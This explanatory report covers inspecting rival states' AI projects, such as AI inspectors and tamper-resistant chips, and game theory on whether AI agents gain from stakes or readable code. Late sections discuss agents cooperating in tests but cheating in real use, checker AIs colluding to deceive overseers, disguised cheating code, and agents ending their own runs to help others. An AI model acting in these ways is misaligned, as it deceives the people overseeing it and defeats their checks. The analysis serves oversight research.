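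The superpowers solved a smaller version of this problem in the 1980s. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it proposed a sensor at the exit of a missile factory. The sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the arrangement good enough, and it revealed far fewer of either side's secrets.

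"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes a way to inspect AI projects. An AI inspector would examine the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. The paper calls the idea speculative.

Each side would need different assurances about the AI inspector. The host would need to know that the rival had not designed it to leak secrets, which is easier if the host runs it on an isolated computer, releases only a yes or no answer, and erases it afterwards. The rival would need to know that the host had not altered the inspector, fed it false records or hidden some machines from it. Both would need to trust the inspector's judgement, even when engineers had written code to fool it.

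False alarms could wreck the arrangement even if neither side cheated. An inspector that checked once a day and wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of checks would have a 97 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make agreements harder to keep, because a state that obeys may be punished anyway. The United States could cite the position of the Krasnoyarsk radar as evidence, but a government that had only a machine's verdict would have to ask for a closer look, which would again risk exposing secrets.

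### Chips with built-in guarantees

Engineers could also build inspection into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would produce statements about the chip's work that outsiders could check. A company could use them to show that it had trained no model above an agreed size, or that a model had passed agreed safety tests, without handing over its code, data or weights. A military data centre could stay disconnected from all outside networks and release only short statements of compliance.

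Rival governments would then have to trust the extra processor and its case. They have some reason to be suspicious, since the US National Security Agency may have deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to design the hardware.

| Who designs it | What each side has to trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One country or company, with foreign review | That reviewers would find any hidden flaw | Flaws in the physical case are hard to spot |
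| Both sides together | That its own engineers questioned every choice | Rivals have to work closely together |
| Each side makes one of two processors, whose outputs must match | Its own processor | Both still need to trust the case around the two, and the cost rises |

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, staff from each bloc and close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 doctored devices, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Sampling therefore offers some protection against cheating on a large training run, which would take many doctored devices, but less against the theft of a powerful model, which might take only one.

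Honest statements from one data centre would also not reveal a secret project in another. Governments would have to register chip factories, chips and data centres, and use their intelligence agencies to look for unregistered ones. A state could still claim to have lost some chips and use them in secret.

The complete device was only a proposal in April 2025. Companies already sell chips with security modules, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra might supply some of the parts. But Aarne and Petrie thought existing commercial products would often not be secure enough for rival governments. They expected the device's case to need the most new work, because engineers have better methods for proving software correct than for proving a box tamper-proof.

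### Vulnerability by another route

Some versions of the plan would make the blocs vulnerable to each other again. The chips would need regular licences to keep running, and each bloc could withhold the other's licences. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM. A government could halt a rival's project without using hackers or missiles, and could restart the chips if it had made a mistake.

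Chips could also enforce agreed rules by blocking forbidden training. But if one country secretly found a way round the rules, it could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think chips that only report may often support a more stable agreement, because a country that learned of cheating could resume its own work at once.

They also estimate whether rivals would keep such an agreement. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth one and a half times as much to a state as the present balance of power, and that the first to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning. They find that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

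That result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. Suppose the present balance is worth 100, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If cheating gives a 75 per cent chance of a win worth 150, its expected value is 112.5, and a risk of catastrophe of about 11 per cent cancels the gain. If winning were worth 300, the risk would have to be about 56 per cent. A government that expects to dominate the world if it wins may well value winning that highly.

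### A promise to leave nuclear deterrents alone

Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrower guarantee, under which a state could keep developing AI but would promise not to create technology that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. Governments could check part of this promise without new chips. They can already foresee the threat from advanced missile defence, and the ABM Treaty shows that they can restrict it.

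A weapon that nobody has thought of yet is harder to rule out, because that would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Such monitoring might become possible if AI running on these chips eventually did most of the research, though Aarne and Petrie expect it to be intrusive and very difficult. For example, the same study of the ocean might help both climate scientists and submarine hunters, so a record of the calculations would not establish their purpose.

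A country that is behind also has reason to ask for more. By the time its rival is close to inventing such a weapon, it may be too far behind economically and technically to insist on anything. So it may use its present strength to demand limits on AI itself, such as caps on training or access to the rival's best models. The leading country would prefer the narrower promise, which lets it keep its lead.

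The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect shield under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, change its routines at random and disconnect important systems from networks. If he is right, a state that gave this guarantee would lose little. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, so a government that feared a breakthrough would still want proof that its rival was keeping the promise.

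### What companies and governments have offered

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can learn things about a company's models that a satellite cannot detect.

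These evaluators would come from third parties, however, not from a rival government. Coe and Vaynman explain that a third party can in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting on compliance and keeping everything else secret. Both sides must trust it to report cheating, and the host must also trust it to keep out spies. China has no obvious reason to trust evaluators it did not choose, working inside American companies. The pledges are also voluntary and cover only two of the frontier companies.

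*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Beijing calls it AI. This difference matters little while the two governments are only talking, but a treaty would have to define what it limited.

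The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

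None of these measures would let one government check the other's AI projects. Sharing a testing method does not show that the other side uses it, and the incident channel works only if the country with the problem decides to report it.

A modest step towards real inspection would be to test finished models on a few chips that both countries trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for a period when such chips are scarce. Each government could confirm the results of the other's safety tests without seeing the model, but it would learn nothing about models the other side withheld from testing.

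How much inspection rivals will accept may depend on politics as much as engineering. In the 1980s Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing opposition to inspectors after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between enemies that had expected each other to cheat. They then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive inspection.

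## Would AI agents gain from being open to harm or inspection by one another?

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating a purchase or running experiments. Two agents could often gain by cooperating, but each may fear that the other will cheat. An agent can reassure its partner by giving the partner the power to harm it, or by letting the partner read its code. Both methods work in theory, and language models can already play simple versions of the games involved. Current systems meet few of the conditions these methods require, because nobody can read a neural network the way they would read a set of rules, and an agent with backup copies may have little to lose.

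### Posting a stake

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by sending their children to live at a rival's court. Thomas Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as a modern exchange of hostages, with each country's cities exposed to the other's weapons. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business, arguing that firms can make their promises believable by making investments that would lose their value if the relationship broke down.

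The prisoner's dilemma shows why a hostage, or stake, might help two AI agents. Each agent either cooperates or cheats. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and its partner gets nothing. Cheating earns an agent more whatever its partner does, so two self-interested agents both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

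Now suppose each agent hands over something it values at *h*. If an agent cheats while its partner cooperates, the partner destroys this stake, so the cheater earns 5 − *h*. With a stake of 2, cheating earns 3, the same as cooperating, and with a larger stake it earns less.

An agent may still cheat because it expects its partner to do so. If *q* is the chance that the partner cooperates, the agent can expect:

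cooperating = 3*q*

cheating = (5 − *h*)*q* + (1 − *q*)

Cooperating is at least as good as not cooperating when *q*, the agent's confidence in its partner, is at least 1 ÷ (*h* − 1), where *h* is its stake. An agent with a larger stake therefore needs less confidence in its partner, falling from 50 per cent with a stake of 3 to about 11 per cent with a stake of 10.

A stake also lets its holder extort the agent that handed it over. An agent that has handed over a stake of 10 might pay almost 10 to save it. The arrangement raises that agent's earnings only from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, so it should refuse to take part if the risk of losing the whole stake this way is above 2 ÷ *h*, where *h* is the size of the stake. For a stake of 10, that limit is 20%.

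| Stake | Confidence needed that the partner will cooperate | Highest risk of extortion worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% |

Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a player can gain by committing irreversibly to a conditional choice, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. Such commitments help extortionists as well as honest partners. A human extortionist might be bluffing, since destroying the stake brings no profit. The threat is more believable if a program will automatically delete the stake unless it receives payment, especially if the victim can read the program's code.

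The holder might also keep the stake. If each stake is worth 10 to both agents, an agent that cheats loses its own stake but keeps its partner's. It earns 5 − 10 + 10 = 5, so the stakes do not give it a reason to cooperate. Each stake has to be worth at least 2 more to its owner than to its holder. Williamson remarked that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the plainer one as a hostage, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. An AI agent might similarly hand over the only copy of an encrypted file but keep the key, without which the file is worthless.

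An outside party could hold both stakes instead. If it destroyed the stake of any agent that cheated, even when both did, any stake above 2 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did. But the agents would have to agree on the terms. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language-model agents in dilemmas of this kind, lets each agent propose a contract and then has the agents vote to choose one. It cites an earlier result that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to them unilaterally.

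### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. He described a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Two copies of it earn 3 each. If one player switches to any different program, the remaining copy cheats, and the player who switched earns 1 at most. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

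Matching exact code is too brittle for practical use. Two companies might write programs that behave identically, but a different variable name or an extra space would make the programs cheat each other.

A program could instead simulate its partner to predict its move. But if the partner does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies its move. If it skips the simulation 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. A program that always cheats gets a payoff of 5 from it 5 per cent of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Its average payoff is 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

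Reading unfamiliar code is harder than these small examples suggest. At an open tournament in 2013, programmers could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

### When proof backfires

A program might also look for a mathematical proof of what its partner will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compared two programs that do this. The first, DUPOC, cheats unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate. The second, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will cheat. Both search only for proofs up to a set length.

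Critch and colleagues proved that two wary programs cooperate and two trusting ones cheat, if their searches have a generous length limit. Most people expect the opposite. The researchers had asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two wary programs would do, and around 95 per cent guessed that both would cheat.

The two wary programs don't need the endless chain that people often imagine, in which each has to prove that the other has proved that it has proved something. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, provides a shortcut. Consider the sentence "If the agents can verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose the programs did verify it. They could then prove that they will cooperate, and a wary program that has such a proof does cooperate. Verifying the sentence would therefore lead to cooperation, which is all the sentence claims, so the sentence is true.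 This reasoning is a proof of the sentence, and it is short enough for the programs to find.

The same reasoning works if "cheat" replaces "cooperate", so two trusting programs find a proof that they will cheat each other, and they cheat because of it.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate because neither knows enough about the other to predict bad behaviour. If they share more information, each may become confident that the other is about to cheat, and act first. Critch and colleagues therefore advise organisations to adopt the wary rule before becoming more transparent. Their warning is based on logic, not case histories, but it is a good reason not to assume that openness always builds trust.

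Critch and colleagues guessed that when the wary program meets the trusting one, the wary one would cheat and the trusting one would cooperate, but nobody had proved it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for a particular system of logic. Swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must do opposite things. The wary program never cooperates with a program that cheats, so it must be the one that cheats, and the trusting program gets nothing.

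Duclaux and colleagues also studied populations of eight kinds of program, including these two, in which more successful kinds became more common over time. Every population they simulated from a random starting mixture ended in full cooperation. The wary program seems important to this, since it makes up at least one-ninth of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.

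These results come from theorems about programs that nobody ran against each other. A computer could in principle finish the search for a proof, but it would take far too long. The wary program is also useful only if it is easy to prove that its partner will cooperate. It cheats a partner that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled for a proof.

### Sharing a secret with a safe partner

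Even agents with readable code may have secrets, and secrets can prevent a deal. Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating over a patent worth 100, and going to court would cost each side 20. Agent B has evidence that would win the case 80 per cent of the time, so it can expect 80 − 20 = 60 from a trial, and agent A can expect 20 − 20 = 0. A settlement that gave B 70 and A 30 would be better for both. But A has not seen the evidence, so it assumes B is bluffing and offers very little.

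B could show A the evidence, but A might then prepare a rebuttal. If the rebuttal cut B's chance of winning to 40 per cent, B could expect only 20 from a trial, and A would have no reason to offer 70. B therefore keeps its evidence secret, and the case goes to court.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes that agents disclose such information conditionally. B's program would first read A's program, and would release the evidence only if A's program was bound both to offer 70 after seeing it and not to use it in court. B would then get 70 instead of 60, and A would get 30 instead of nothing.

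DiGiovanni and Clifton identify cases in which conditional disclosure leads to full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not. They also prove that, under certain conditions, agents can reach efficient deals without a mediator, even when efficiency is judged with all private information known. States face a similar problem when they want to prove that a weapons programme is harmless without exposing it to attack. But conditional disclosure works only if an agent's program controls what the agent does. The commitment in its code is worthless if the agent's owner can copy the evidence and give it to a lawyer.

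### Experiments with language models

Language models can read code and prose that are too messy for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well they do this, using 239 programs that people wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether that program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

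The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names from the code. It was right 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Several other models did about as well when they reasoned step by step. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

Accuracy of this kind could be enough to make honesty pay. Suppose a reader judges any program correctly with probability *a*, cooperates with those it thinks will cooperate, and cheats the rest. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

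honest program = 3*a*

cheating program = 5(1 − *a*) + *a* = 5 − 4*a*

An honest program does better than a cheat once *a* exceeds five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. At 88 per cent, an honest program earns 2.64 on average and a cheat earns 1.48. But nobody had written the 239 programs to fool a language model. If the reader still recognised honest programs 88 per cent of the time but a disguised cheat fooled it more than 41 per cent of the time, cheating would again be the better strategy. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are probably better at both reading code and disguising it.

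Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each new match, the agents saw the code their opponents had used in the previous one and could rewrite their own. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

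The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their earnings replaced both other groups. Cooperation may have succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the training data contain a great deal about how to play it.

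The programs also relied less and less on reading their opponent's code, which they examined most in the first match. After that, they mainly reacted to how the opponent had played. Past behaviour may be easier to use than code in repeated games, so the experiments only partly test transparency.

Glass replaced the code with nine strategies written in ordinary English, which he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to apply. In each round, one player had 60 units to keep or split equally with the other, and could read the other's strategy before deciding. Smaller sums were worth more per unit, so the receiver gained about five times as much from a split as the giver lost. Every strategy played both roles against every other and against itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

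| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Share with anyone who would share with me | 59.1 |
| Share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with takers | 59.0 |
| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies shared with those that seemed cooperative, fair or responsive, and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result does not depend on one judge's quirks.

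The result depends on the judges' shared habits. When two players each share only if the other would, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent answers. Claude chose sharing, which helped the top strategy win. A more suspicious judge could have chosen the other answer without breaking any rule. The scores also depend on which nine strategies were included.

In Glass's game, the judge also carries out each strategy exactly as written, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another, whereas real agents could.

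### What present systems lack

A short program's code determines what it will do, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Even if those weights were published, a partner could not tell from them whether the model intended to cheat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had their models write programs partly because code is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

Two agents could compare weights to check that they run on the same model, much as Tennenholtz's programs check that their code matches. But copies of a model behave differently under different instructions, such as when one works for a buyer and the other for a seller, so matching weights would not be enough for either agent to predict what the other will do.

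Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a partner agent might read it. But OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported a decline in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

An agent could also bind itself with a small, readable program and keep the model behind it private. Two shopping agents, for example, might use a script that releases payment only after delivery. This works when the script controls everything that matters to the deal. If one agent's model can cancel the payment through another account, inspecting the script doesn't protect the other agent.

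Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If both agents can replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to their partner but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so transparency adds nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that had shown its partner a cooperative program would swap in a cheating one and earn 5 instead of 3. The partner can work this out and will cheat as well.

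Testing an agent's behaviour has the same weakness, as Duclaux and colleagues note. An agent that can tell tests from real transactions can cooperate in every test and cheat in the real ones. AI developers already worry that models can recognise evaluations. Tamper-resistant chips might show which program ran, but they are not yet secure enough for rivals to rely on.

Stakes have a different problem, which is that software is easy to copy. If an agent hands over a file as its stake and has a 90 per cent chance of restoring it from a backup, it loses on average only a tenth of the file's value when the partner destroys it. The stake would then have to be worth 20 instead of 2 to remove the gain from cheating. The partner would also have to know about the backup to ask for the larger stake, and a dishonest agent would hide it.

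Threatening to shut an agent down may not deter it either. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An agent willing to end its own run will probably not change its behaviour to avoid being shut down.

Money, computing time and access to a service make better stakes because nobody can restore them from a backup. They usually belong to the company or person the agent works for, though. The risk of losing them gives the owner a reason to control the agent, but the agent may not care about the loss.

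Finally, an agent holding its partner's stake must still be able to destroy it after the partner cheats, much as a nuclear power needs a second-strike capability. If the partner can disable the agent first, the threat will not deter cheating. An automatic system run by a third party would be safer, provided neither agent could break into it.

### When cooperation is the danger

People do not always want AI agents to cooperate with one another. Some safety methods use one AI to check another's work, or have two AIs argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot mistakes. Suppose each system would gain by reporting the other's faults, whatever the other did, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating would mean deceiving their overseers together.

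In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs with more information about each other could generally sustain more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges where they had very little. The designers of a safety method might therefore want to limit how much a checking AI can learn about the AI it checks. Making every AI readable to every other could help two shopping agents complete a sale, but could also help a dishonest system find out whether its inspector would keep quiet.

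Designers could avoid this by letting people, but not other agents, read an agent's code. That would help human overseers, but it would give up the trust between agents that readable code is supposed to create.

### Stakes between humans and AI

Humans and advanced AI systems might become vulnerable to each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses formal models to argue that under today's law the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best to destroy the other or permanently remove its power, even though the conflict would be very damaging. The article adds that existing law makes this danger worse.

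Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, for the sake of human safety. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* contrasts these rights with the protection from needless harm that some animals have, and stresses that only certain kinds of rights would make people safer.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how trade could help. Suppose uneasy peace without trade is worth 1 a year to each side, and peace with trade is worth 3. Winning a conflict is worth 5 a year, and losing is worth nothing. If each side has an even chance of winning, it can expect 2.5 a year from a fight, which is better than peace without trade but worse than peace with it.

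Without trade, a side has reason to attack if it puts its chance of winning above 20 per cent; trade raises that threshold to 60 per cent. A side that is 80 per cent sure of victory has an expected payoff of 4 from fighting, so it will still attack its trading partner. On these numbers, rights would work best while neither side is clearly stronger, and could fail if AI became far more capable than people.

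Property would also give an AI system something of its own to lose, since a court could take its money if it broke a contract. As with other stakes, whoever could seize the money might abuse that power, so the AI would have to believe that a frightened government would not take its savings. The government would have to accept that the AI could use those savings to buy computers, robots and influence. The AI would also have to value what it owned, and nobody can yet check that assumption about its goals.

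Another proposal is to keep AI physically dependent on people, for example by designing data centres that cannot run without human workers. An AI that wiped out humanity would then soon stop running too, without anyone having to order retaliation. This might deter an AI that wanted to keep running, but it would also give that AI a reason to seek control of robots and power plants before doing anything openly hostile. Even without a hostile AI, the dependence would weaken each time a company automated another power station or chip factory, which companies have good commercial reasons to do.
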